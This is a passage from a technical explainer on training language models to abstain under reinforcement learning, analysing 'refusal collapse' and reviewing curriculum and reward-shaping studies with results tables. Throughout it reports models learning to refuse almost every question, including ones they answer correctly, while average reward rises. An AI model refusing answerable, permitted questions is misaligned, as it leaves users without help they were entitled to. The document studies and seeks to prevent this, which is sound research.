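σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The model answers 88% of the time at v = 2, half the time at v = 0, and less than 1% of the time at v = −5.

Let m = (1 + λ)p − λ, the average score for answering a question with pass rate p. Training should raise v when m is positive and lower it when m is negative. The size of the push on v is

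σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m.

The factor in front is the slope of the S-shaped curve, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. A model that almost never answers gets almost no evidence about the reward for answering.

Developers expect the usual drift penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model, to prevent extreme changes. But if the gate score started at v₀, the pull back towards it is

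σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × β(v₀ − v),

which contains the same slope factor. The distance v₀ − v grows as the gate closes, but the slope shrinks much faster. The table shows an example in which answering loses 1 point on average, v₀ = 2 and β = 0.01.

| Gate score v | Chance of answering | Push towards abstaining | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0066 | 0.0005 |
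| −10 | 0.005% | 0.000045 | 0.000005 |

The two forces balance only at v = −98, where the model effectively never answers. Long before v falls that low, both forces are too weak to move the gate noticeably.

The usual direction of the divergence averages over the trained model's current behaviour, so responses it has stopped giving barely count. According to Che and colleagues, averaging over the original model's behaviour instead would keep the answer rate above a floor proportional to β. They also calculate how large β must be before always abstaining scores worse than the original behaviour. In an example fitted to public benchmark results, where the model starts by answering 88% of questions, β must be about 0.12. Typical values of β are 0.001 to 0.05.

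### Three conditions for collapse

A closing gate is the right outcome for a question that the model usually gets wrong. It becomes a collapse when the gate also closes on questions the model usually gets right. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, this takes three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

1. Answering everything loses points on the training mix, which means that the average pass rate is below the answering threshold.
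2. All questions share one bounded readout, the part of the model that turns an internal signal of confidence into a decision.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model takes during training.

The first condition depends on the penalty and the questions as well as the model. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would have got between 68% and 78% of the AA-Omniscience questions right if it had answered all of them. That is enough to earn points at λ = 1 but not at λ = 9.

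The second condition explains how hard questions affect easy ones. If every question had its own gate, each gate would settle on the correct side of the threshold, apart from borderline cases. A real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A simple version of the shared readout is

v = b + cφ,

where φ is the confidence signal, which lies between 0 and 1, c is the gate's sensitivity to that signal, and b is a general tendency to answer. Suppose λ = 4.5 and half the questions have a pass rate of 90% and half 20%. Answering earns 0.45 points on the first kind and loses 3.4 on the second. If the gates start equally open, the average push on b is about −1.5 times the slope, so b falls and the gate closes on both kinds. A larger c could keep the easy questions open, but c grows only with the logarithm of training time. Because φ can't exceed 1, even the strongest confidence signal adds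 no more than c to the gate score.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides independent evidence that models share a readout in this way. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models to judge whether Python programs were correct or buggy, and used gradients to estimate how far an update on one program would move the verdict on another. In the first model, updates on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy ones 89% as much as updates on other buggy programs did. In the second, the figure was 99%. When they trained the first model on buggy programs alone, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 updates.

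Che and colleagues propose removing the third condition by making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only afterwards.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

The average reward usually rises during a collapse, because a model loses no points when it refuses to answer. In the half-and-half example, answering everything scores about −1.48 points per question and refusing everything scores 0. The ideal policy, which answers only the easy questions, scores about 0.23. Going from answering everything to refusing everything therefore achieves 87% of the possible improvement.

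The shape of the curve follows from the gate. Suppose the model answers only a small share P of questions and loses D points on each answer, on average. When P is small, the slope factor is close to P, so the gate score falls at a rate of about DP and P itself falls at a rate of about DP². The solution is

P ≈ 1/(Dt),

where t is training time. The average loss, D × P, is therefore about 1/t whatever the value of D. Ten times as much training cuts the remaining loss to a tenth, and the reward creeps up towards zero. Che and colleagues prove a version of this law for the shared readout, accurate up to logarithmic factors.

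Successful training can produce a similar curve, so a developer also needs to track coverage, especially on questions the model is known to answer correctly when it isn't allowed to abstain.

### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions with λ = 4.5, which puts the answering threshold at about 82%. To meet the first condition, they mixed the questions so that the model's pass rate was between 15% and 35% on four fifths of them and at least 90% on the rest. They restricted the first word of each response to a choice between answering and refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model.

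On 500 easy questions held out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000, it was at most 0.00002. The model's accuracy when forced to respond stayed between 94% and 97%, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

Che and colleagues identified the cause with a control experiment. They repeated each run with the same random numbers and kept the drift penalty, but removed the reward updates from the hard questions. The median probability of answering an easy question stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the updates from hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy ones in the original runs. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the gradient of the drift penalty was below 10⁻⁹, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

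A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates, but later recovered. The median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, so a developer who stopped then would have had a model that refused almost everything. The median returned to 1.0 between updates 6,310 and 7,943, but the average was only 0.65 at the end because the model still refused some questions that it could answer. The theory allows for this late recovery. As the gate's sensitivity slowly grows, the few remaining answers come increasingly from questions that the model gets right, until answering earns points on average and the gate reopens.

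These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism but poor evidence for how often it occurs, because they used one model family, short questions and a mix designed to cause the problem. They also forced the decision into the first word, which few developers would do.

### When accuracy rises in time

Bottman and Oblomkov observed the same collapse without that first-word choice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school word problems from GSM8K and let it reason before giving either a number or "I don't know". It initially got 70.1% of the problems right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of λ = 2.34. They trained it for 100 updates at penalties above and below that value.

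| Error penalty λ | Threshold | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At λ = 2.9, answering everything would have lost points at first, but the model avoided collapse because it got better at maths. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 updates, and from then on answering gained more points than it lost. At λ = 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering, well short of the 90% it needed. It ended up refusing even problems that it had originally solved in eight attempts out of eight. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving accuracy and disappearing answers.

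The milder penalties did not teach the model to judge individual problems well either. When the penalty was below break-even, the model still answered most of the problems whose original pass rates were under the threshold. The average pass rate of the whole mix seems to have mattered more than the pass rate of any one problem, as would be expected from a shared readout.

Some published attempts at training abstention avoided collapse. *TruthRL* (2025) reduced hallucination by rewarding right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1. Abstention became more likely when a group of sampled responses contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less likely when the group also contained a right answer. Che and colleagues class both *TruthRL* and *TIAR* (2026) as using λ = 1. They argue that the success of both methods fits their theory, because at this setting answering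 every question earns more reward than abstaining once accuracy exceeds 50%.

But training can also succeed with λ above 1. Mohamadi and colleagues got selective abstention on logic puzzles at λ = 2 and λ = 5. At λ = 10, the abstention rate on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around update 80, then fell to 10% by update 300, while the rate on the harder ones stayed above 95%. Only at λ = 20 did the model abstain on everything. On competition mathematics, even λ = 10 produced a usable model, which abstained on 34% of problems and cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%.

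High accuracy probably explains much of this. Models given the same training without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles and 89% of the maths problems right. Answering everything beats refusing everything only when accuracy is above 83% at λ = 5, 91% at λ = 10 and 95% at λ = 20, so the trouble began roughly where we would expect from the first condition. The comparison is approximate because the penalised models started training with different accuracies. The recovery on the puzzles also shows that a model can meet the first condition without collapsing permanently.

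### How group normalisation replaces the penalty

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can undo the developer's choice of λ. Suppose λ = 9 and a model abstains in seven of eight rollouts and answers in one.

- If the answer is right, it earns 1. The group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65.
- If the answer is wrong, it earns −9. The average is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so its advantage is −7.875/2.98, or about −2.65.

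A wrong answer now counts as much as a right one. This holds for every positive λ, because λ scales both the wrong answer's distance from the average reward and the standard deviation that distance is divided by. When only one of G rollouts gives an answer, its advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the effective threshold is 50%.

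This applies when the model answers a question less than about once per group. At λ = 4.5, the updates make answers more likely on questions with pass rates between 50% and 82%, even though the model should decline these questions under the scoring rule. When answers are more common, the updates make them less likely. The answer rate on such questions should therefore settle at around one per group, so it is determined by the group size rather than the penalty.

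Normalisation did not cause the collapse in the trivia experiments, because Che and colleagues left out the division there. They tested its effects separately, on a four-parameter gate attached to a frozen model, and the measurements closely matched the theory. When they quadrupled the group size, for instance, the answer rate at which the penalty stopped mattering fell by a factor of 3.8. They also found that normalisation speeds up the collapse while answers are still fairly common, with the loss shrinking like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

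Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the shift also depends on how widely pass rates vary. Two training sets with the same average pass rate could therefore have different effective thresholds, though Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model to check this. A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting the group average without dividing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) does this when training one model to follow whatever accuracy target the prompt sets.

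### Why discarding empty groups does not help

Once a model refuses almost everything, most groups contain only abstentions and produce no update. If the model answers one time in 1,000, this is true of 99.2% of groups of eight responses. One remedy is to discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch is full, as some online filters do.

Suppose a program samples 1,000 groups and eight of them contain an answer. The other 992 contribute nothing, so the whole push comes from the same eight whether or not a filter removes the rest. Filtering moves the model further with each update, but each update requires about 125 times as many rollouts. Che and colleagues prove that the expected push from the reward per rollout is exactly the same with or without the filter. If answering loses points on average, the model still collapses into refusing everything, but in fewer updates.

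The filter also weakens the drift penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour once per update. With the filter, the same number of rollouts produces 125 times fewer updates.

Che and colleagues confirmed the result by exact calculation but could not test it on a real model. The model they used almost always answered or almost always refused each question, so the filter used up its sampling allowance at the first update. The proof covers only filters that discard groups that produce no update. A curriculum that drops informative groups changes the push itself and can make a collapse more or less likely.

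### What this means for choosing questions

None of these experiments combined a difficulty band with an error penalty, so the consequences for curricula are inferred from the scoring rule. The main inference is that a difficulty band that works well for teaching mathematics can make refusing everything the best policy.

Suppose a curriculum keeps only questions with pass rates between 25% and 75%. At λ = 3 the answering threshold is 75%, so answering any of these questions scores no better on average than abstaining, and only ties at the very top of the range. Always abstaining therefore gets the highest possible average score on this training set, and better optimisation would not help. The harm appears when the model also refuses users' easy questions, which the curriculum had filtered out because the model had already mastered them.

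Smaller penalties can cause trouble too. The table assumes that pass rates are spread evenly across the band.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold | Share of the band worth answering | Average score for answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 83% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | −0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | None | −1.00 |
| 4.5 | 82% | None | −1.75 |

At λ = 2, a sixth of the questions are still worth answering, but answering all of them loses points, so the first condition for collapse holds. With this band, any penalty above 1 meets that condition unless the model improves quickly enough.

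Adding easy questions helps, but the mix may need a lot of them. Suppose again that λ = 4.5 and the model solves easy questions 90% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. If x is the share of easy questions, answering everything pays when

0.45x > 3.4(1 − x),

or when x is above about 88%. At λ = 1, 43% would be enough. At λ = 9, no mix of these questions would work, because answering the easy ones only breaks even.

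An ordinary curriculum would select questions with high variance, p(1 − p). This is 0.16 for the hard questions and 0.09 for the easy ones, so it would select more of the hard ones. That is sensible for teaching the model to solve them, but it lowers the average pass rate and brings the mix closer to collapse.

The curriculum should also estimate difficulty from attempts in which the model has to answer, because counting abstentions as failures makes easy questions look hard. If a model can solve a question 95% of the time but abstains on it half the time, only 47.5% of its rollouts are right, and the curriculum would treat the question as medium difficulty. If the model abstained on everything, the curriculum would treat every question as impossible.

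Filling the training set with easy questions can cause the opposite problem. The GSM8K runs with low penalties suggest that a model may keep answering everything when doing so earns enough reward. Changing the reward can have a similar effect. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a model trained with a reward for declining that tracked its success rate ended up almost never declining.

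The shared-readout equation suggests aiming between these two failures. When the average pass rate is close to the answering threshold, gains on easy questions roughly cancel losses on hard ones, so training has little effect on the general tendency to answer. It then mostly changes the gate's sensitivity to confidence, which is what a developer wants to train. A curriculum would have to keep adjusting the mix of questions to stay near that balance, because the model's accuracy changes during training. Alternatively, a developer can let accuracy rise before training abstention, as *KARL* (2026) does with a two-stage method intended to prevent early collapse.

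## What happens when a curriculum is used to train abstention?

A few experiments since 2024 have used curricula to train abstention. In most of them, the curriculum reduced over-refusal, and the model answered more questions with about the same reliability. Most of these curricula either postpone abstention until the model can answer or limit the reward it can get by abstaining. Few keep the model on questions of medium difficulty.

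### Easy questions first

In a 2025 contest run by Meta, systems answered questions about photographs, many of them taken with smart glasses. A right answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering scored better on average than refusing only when the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won the first of the contest's three tasks.

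The team first trained the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision to imitate answers and refusals written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. After this training, the model still lost points by answering, which Che and colleagues identify as a condition for refusal collapse. The team then applied GRPO with the contest's scoring as the reward, and the model came to refuse 91% of questions.

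The team's remedy was to sort the training questions by whether GPT-4.1 answered them correctly, and to train in three stages:

1. The model sees only the easy questions, of which there were about 1,300.
2. It sees easy and hard questions in equal numbers.
3. It sees one easy question for every two hard ones, as in the contest.

The table gives results on held-out questions, without web search.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average score |
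|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 50.1% | 23.7% | −0.238 |
| Then GRPO, no curriculum | 5.9% | 3.2% | 90.9% | 0.027 |
| Then GRPO, three stages | 19.0% | 9.7% | 71.3% | 0.093 |

With the curriculum, the model answered three times as many questions as without it, and about two thirds of its answers were right either way. It was still very cautious, and gave about a quarter fewer right answers than after imitation alone. Every other team's model on the leaderboard for that task was even more cautious, refusing more than 80% of questions.

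The model refused 6% of questions after the first stage, 36% after the second and 59% after the third. Easy questions alone therefore taught almost no abstention, and 60% of all responses after the first stage were wrong answers. These figures seem to come from a version with web search, because the final-stage results match that version's exactly, so they are not comparable with the 91%.

This curriculum is not automatic, because another model's successes define "easy" and the schedule doesn't react to the learner. The paper also doesn't report whether the two GRPO runs trained for equally long, so some of the gain could come from extra training.

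### Harder conversations when the model is ready

Models often do badly when a user reveals a task bit by bit. In one example, a user asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes. The model guesses ten before it has learned how many tomatoes Steve eats or how many a vine produces. It keeps guessing as the user adds facts, and its final answer is wrong.

Li (2025), in *Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards in Curriculum RL to Alleviate Lost-in-Conversation*, used a curriculum called RLAAR to teach models to wait. The conference version is Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. Training goes as follows:

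1. The model solves complete problems, each given in a single message. The program records the average reward, say 0.70.
2. The program splits each problem into two messages. In 10% of conversations it withholds part of the problem, and the model earns 1 point for abstaining at the end. In the other 90% it earns 1 point for the right final answer. Any other final response earns 0.
3. When the recent average reward reaches 80% of the original level, here 0.56, the program splits problems into three messages, then four, then five.
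4. For the last 100 updates, the number of messages varies at random.

Here, the model should abstain because the user has not supplied enough information, regardless of its own ability. The program can identify which conversations are incomplete because it made them incomplete.

Li trained on school maths and coding problems and tested on those plus two other kinds of task. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in split conversations rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its accuracy on complete problems, and its abstention on unsolvable conversations rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Abstention on database queries, which were not in the training data, rose from 31% to 70%. Training the model to imitate conversations by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised average abstention only to 49.0% and left relative accuracy almost unchanged.

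Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, show how much of this depends on the curriculum. The curriculum makes conversations longer only after the model reaches a set share of the original reward, called the gate.

| Setting | Updates before the final stage | Accuracy relative to complete problems | Abstention when unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| No curriculum | 0 | 63.2% | 57.8% |
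| Gate at 100% | Over 1,000 | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| Gate at 90% | 470 | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gate at 80% | 90 | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Gate at 70% | 70 | 62.1% | 60.7% |
| Gate at 60% | 40 | 40.9% | 47.6% |

Rewarding abstention on unsolvable conversations produced about three quarters of the improvement in abstention, without any curriculum. The curriculum contributed more to accuracy, where it produced two thirds of the gain.

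The runs did not all get the same amount of training. Each stopped 100 updates after reaching the final stage, so the run with the 80% gate had about 190 updates and the run without a curriculum had 100. Extra training can't fully explain the differences, because the runs with looser gates also had more than 100 updates, and their accuracy was either no better or much worse than without a curriculum. It is hard to explain why, in the last row, 40 updates on shorter conversations before the same final stage left the model far worse than skipping them. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the pattern is chance.

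The share of unsolvable conversations mattered at least as much as the gate. When 10% of conversations were unsolvable, relative accuracy was 71.9%. At 50%, the model abstained on 92.8% of unsolvable conversations, but relative accuracy fell to 27.4% because it also abstained when it had everything it needed to answer. Li suggests that abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so it needs little training.

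### Making "I don't know" harder to earn

Auto-CEI changes the reward for refusing to answer while keeping the questions the same. In *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles (BoardgameQA), competition mathematics (MATH) and a planning task in which the model rearranges coloured blocks (Blocksworld).

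The training method is expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly samples answers, keeps the better ones and learns to imitate them. The samples must include some refusals, so the team began with an existing method called R-Tuning. They fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, sampled its answers to the training questions, added an admission of uncertainty to each wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model again on these answers. If the model then refused fewer than about a quarter of validation questions, they repeated the step.

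During expert iteration, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A refusal after L steps of reasoning earns

R = (1 − e^(−c₂(L − c₁))) / (1 + e^(−c₂(L − c₁))).

This is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that crosses zero at L = c₁, so refusals shorter than c₁ lose points and longer ones gain them. The starting value of c₁ is the model's average number of reasoning steps, and c₂ sets the steepness so that a refusal two standard deviations longer than c₁ earns 0.9. With an average of 10 steps and a standard deviation of 4, c₂ is about 0.37.

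| Steps before refusing | Reward when c₁ = 10 | Reward when c₁ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| 6 | −0.63 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 14 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Raising c₁ reduces the credit for every refusal, so the model has to reason for longer to get the same credit. Zhao and colleagues assume that harder problems take more steps, so the length of the reasoning serves as a proxy for difficulty.

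A refusal worth R has a higher expected reward than an answer when the chance of being right is below (1 + R)/2. This threshold changes with the number of reasoning steps. With c₁ = 10, a model maximising expected reward should answer after 6 steps if its chance of being right is above 19%, but after 14 steps only if that chance is above 81%.

The program uses these rewards to choose which answers to fine-tune the model on. It samples several answers to a question, then redraws from them with probabilities proportional to e^(R/τ), where R is the answer's reward and τ is between 0.4 and 0.7. At τ = 0.4, a right answer is about 12 times as likely to be redrawn as a refusal of exactly c₁ steps, but only 1.3 times as likely as a refusal with a reward of 0.9. The program pools the original and redrawn answers, discards the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It repeats this process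 until performance on the validation set stops improving.

The curriculum is an outer loop that moves c₁ to maximise

f = (1 − w) × precision + w × (1 − refusal rate),

where precision is the share of given answers that are right and w is usually 0.2. (The paper writes this weight as λ, but it is not an error penalty.) The program searches by hill climbing. It tries values of c₁ slightly above and below the current one, in steps of at most 0.5, and runs expert iteration to convergence at each. If f rises, it moves there and searches again, and it stops when neither neighbour is better. The search can miss the best value if f has more than one peak, and it is slow because each step requires another full round of training.

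### How much the moving length adds

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with c₁ fixed at its starting value. They also tested a simpler baseline that uses expert iteration to improve the model's reasoning and then applies R-Tuning.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Expert iteration, then R-Tuning | 29.6% | 55.8% | 47.0% |
| MATH | Auto-CEI, fixed c₁ | 27.1% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
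| MATH | Auto-CEI, moving c₁ | 35.6% | 55.6% | 36.1% |
| BoardgameQA | Expert iteration, then R-Tuning | 57.8% | 80.8% | 28.5% |
| BoardgameQA | Auto-CEI, fixed c₁ | 56.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| BoardgameQA | Auto-CEI, moving c₁ | 59.7% | 84.5% | 29.4% |
| Blocksworld | Expert iteration, then R-Tuning | 67.9% | 94.0% | 27.7% |
| Blocksworld | Auto-CEI, fixed c₁ | 68.4% | 93.4% | 26.8% |
| Blocksworld | Auto-CEI, moving c₁ | 74.8% | 91.5% | 18.3% |

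The curriculum clearly helped on MATH, where it cut refusals from 48% to 36% and raised both accuracy and precision. On BoardgameQA and Blocksworld, it led to more answers but slightly lower precision. The published figures imply that the study's objective, f, barely changed on those two tasks, going from 0.816 to 0.817 on BoardgameQA and from 0.894 to 0.896 on Blocksworld, compared with a rise from 0.52 to 0.57 on MATH.

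The simpler baseline matches the full method's f on Blocksworld, has slightly higher precision on two of the three tasks, and refuses slightly less on BoardgameQA. On MATH it also beats Auto-CEI with a fixed c₁ on all three measures. R-Tuning without expert iteration reached the highest precision on MATH, 60.7%, by refusing 68% of the questions. Zhao and colleagues add that R-Tuning already works reliably on easier sets such as GSM8K, which leaves little for a curriculum to improve.

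The comparison with a fixed c₁ changes only the curriculum, but it can't show whether the gradual change helped or the search found a better value of c₁. Training with the final value from the start would distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include that run.

### Answering first, abstaining second

*KARL* (April 2026) postpones the pressure to abstain within a single GRPO run. Each rollout's reward depends on its whole group of eight. If at least one rollout in the group is right, right answers get +1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

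Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and those groups push the model to abstain more. For the first half of training, *KARL* therefore scores half of the questions with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. On those questions, groups without a right answer produce no update. In the second half of training, the new reward applies to every question.

The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results with different first-stage lengths on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

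| Share of training spent in the first stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| 75% | 43.9% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |

This is the cleanest test of a schedule among these studies, because the model, questions and length of training stay the same. When a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, switching halfway gives the best result, at 26 net points per 100 questions compared with 19 to 22 for the other rows. This advantage could come from the mix of rewards rather than their order, because the halfway schedule uses the ordinary reward on a quarter of the questions over the whole run, and the study does not test spreading that quarter evenly through training.

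The first stage needs to preserve some abstention. When *KARL* used the ordinary reward on every question in that stage, abstention disappeared and did not return in the second stage, because there were no abstentions left for the reward to reinforce.

Whether *KARL* beats the fixed reward used in *TruthRL* (λ = 1) depends on the model and on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Llama got more questions right with *KARL* than with the fixed reward (42.7% compared with 34.9%) but also more wrong (16.7% compared with 11.5%), so *KARL* scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. Qwen2.5-7B got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong with *KARL*, compared with 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong with the fixed reward. If the penalty equals the credit, the fixed reward scores higher on Qwen, by 6.8 to 2.1.

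On the study's own reliability score, *KARL* leads the same comparison by 51.3 to 26.0. The score is (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T, where T is the share of right answers, U the share of abstentions and F the share of wrong answers. A model that refuses everything scores 0, the same as one that gets everything wrong, so the score penalises heavy abstention far more than an error penalty of 1 does.

*KARL*'s reward also builds in a low answering threshold. Suppose the other seven rollouts in a group all answer, each with a chance p of being right. Ignoring normalisation, answering then earns more than abstaining when

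p > (1 − p)⁷,

or when p is above about 20%. With groups of four, the corresponding figure is 32%. In the experiments, groups of four did produce more abstention (57% compared with 41%), although going from eight to 16 made little difference. A developer who changes the group size to save computing time could therefore also change how cautious the model becomes.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a model to abstain before using reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Granite-3.3-2B on questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning. On MATH, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong, while reinforcement learning alone gave 66% right and 34% wrong, with no abstention. In another version, they instead replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. That model abstained about 60%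 of the time after fine-tuning, and they concluded that reinforcement learning could not correct the excess. This is weak evidence about whether to teach abstention first, because the test sets had only about 100 questions and the two-step runs on MATH used a lower reward for abstaining. Auto-CEI also starts with a model that refuses too much, but its later training makes it harder to earn reward by refusing.

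### Adjusting the credit question by question

*TIAR* (May 2026) starts from the same fixed reward as *TruthRL* and corrects it for difficulty. For each group, the program computes p̂, the share of attempted answers that are right. After the usual normalisation, it adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. With six attempts, abstentions gain 0.67 if only one is right and lose 0.67 if five are.

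The timing of the correction matters in principle because changing the reward itself would also change the group's average and standard deviation, which would weaken the push towards rare right answers on hard questions. In a test of changing the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and the abstention score rose by only 0.15.

However, the evidence that *TIAR* beats a fixed reward is slight. The researchers trained on 656 questions for 20 updates and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that includes unanswerable, outdated and misleading questions. They mainly measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and few of the others. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *TIAR* had a higher F1 score than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven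 as 17 to 14 would be more likely than not.

A correction at 30% strength did worse than both no correction and the full correction. If the method had a real and steady effect, we would expect a result in between. Each result comes from one run, so chance could easily produce this pattern.

*TIAR* is a borderline case of a curriculum. The credit for abstaining on a question changes as the model improves, but the run as a whole follows no schedule. The paper lists a curriculum for the strength of the correction as future work.

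### Question mixes and refusal rewards in a search agent

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, compared several ways to train the same search agent, which was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and answered questions that require several linked searches of Wikipedia. Some runs started from that model, and others from a version that had first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

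One approach mixed unanswerable questions into the training set and rewarded only correct responses. Another gave a fixed reward for refusing, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team's own method, AWA-RL, adapts that reward in two ways:

- Before training, the program estimates the pass rate p on each question. The basic reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, answering pays when p exceeds 50%. At γ = 0.2, it pays above about 25%.
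- During training, the program compares the actual refusal rate with the rate that the estimates predict. If the model refuses too often, the program lowers the reward for refusing on every question. If it refuses too rarely, the program raises it.

The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| Starting point | Method | Right | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | No reward for refusing | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
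| No demonstrations | 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |
| No demonstrations | Fixed reward of 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – |
| No demonstrations | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Demonstrations | No reward for refusing | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Demonstrations | 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| Demonstrations | Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
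| Demonstrations | AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| Demonstrations | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The same mix of questions had opposite effects on the two starting models. One ended up refusing half of the test questions and the other almost none. A fixed reward got the second model to refuse a quarter of questions, so it was capable of learning to refuse. A developer therefore needs to know how a model behaves before training to choose what share of the questions should be unanswerable.

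The collapse at a reward of only 0.05 seems surprising, since under that scheme a model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Normalisation probably caused it by cancelling the size of the reward, much as it can cancel the error penalty. In a group of eight wrong answers and eight refusals, every refusal has an advantage of exactly 1, whether the reward for refusing is 0.05 or 0.9. If few early groups contain a right answer, even a tiny reward pushes the model strongly towards refusal.

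AWA-RL made the most difference to the model without demonstrations, because fixed rewards made that model refuse nearly everything. For the model with demonstrations, AWA-RL had a small advantage over a fixed reward at similar refusal rates. It was roughly 2 points more accurate at about 23% refusals and nearly level at about 40%. The main comparisons don't separate the effect of setting a reward for each question from the effect of the correction made during training, so they don't show whether the schedule is needed.

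### What a curriculum changes

Three of these studies allow a direct comparison of results with and without the curriculum. The last column of the table gives the error penalty at which the two versions would score the same.

| Comparison | Right, without and with | Wrong, without and with | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entry | 5.9%, 19.0% | 3.2%, 9.7% | 2.0 |
| Auto-CEI, MATH | 27.1%, 35.6% | 25.0%, 28.4% | 2.5 |
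| Auto-CEI, BoardgameQA | 56.1%, 59.7% | 9.5%, 10.9% | 2.5 |
| Auto-CEI, Blocksworld | 68.4%, 74.8% | 4.8%, 6.9% | 3.0 |
| *KARL*, NaturalQuestions | 36.0%, 42.7% | 14.0%, 16.7% | 2.5 |

In all five comparisons, the curriculum produced more right answers and more wrong ones, with two to three extra right answers for each extra wrong one. The curriculum is therefore an improvement if a wrong answer is penalised about as much as a right one is rewarded. For a use such as drug dosing, where the penalty might be nine times the reward (λ = 9), the model trained without a curriculum, which abstains more, would score higher in all five cases.

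Curricula may still help at high penalties, since none of these models trained with a penalty as high as 9. A developer who cared about a penalty that high would train both versions with it. But these curricula achieve their gains mostly by undoing excessive refusal, and a developer might undo some of it more easily by adjusting a fixed reward.

### Changing the questions or changing the reward

No study has compared a schedule of questions with a schedule of rewards on the same model, so any ranking of the two is indirect. The best evidence for a question schedule is the contest entry, whose coverage tripled, but it started from a collapsed model and so had the most room to improve. *KARL* and Auto-CEI have better controls and report smaller effects.

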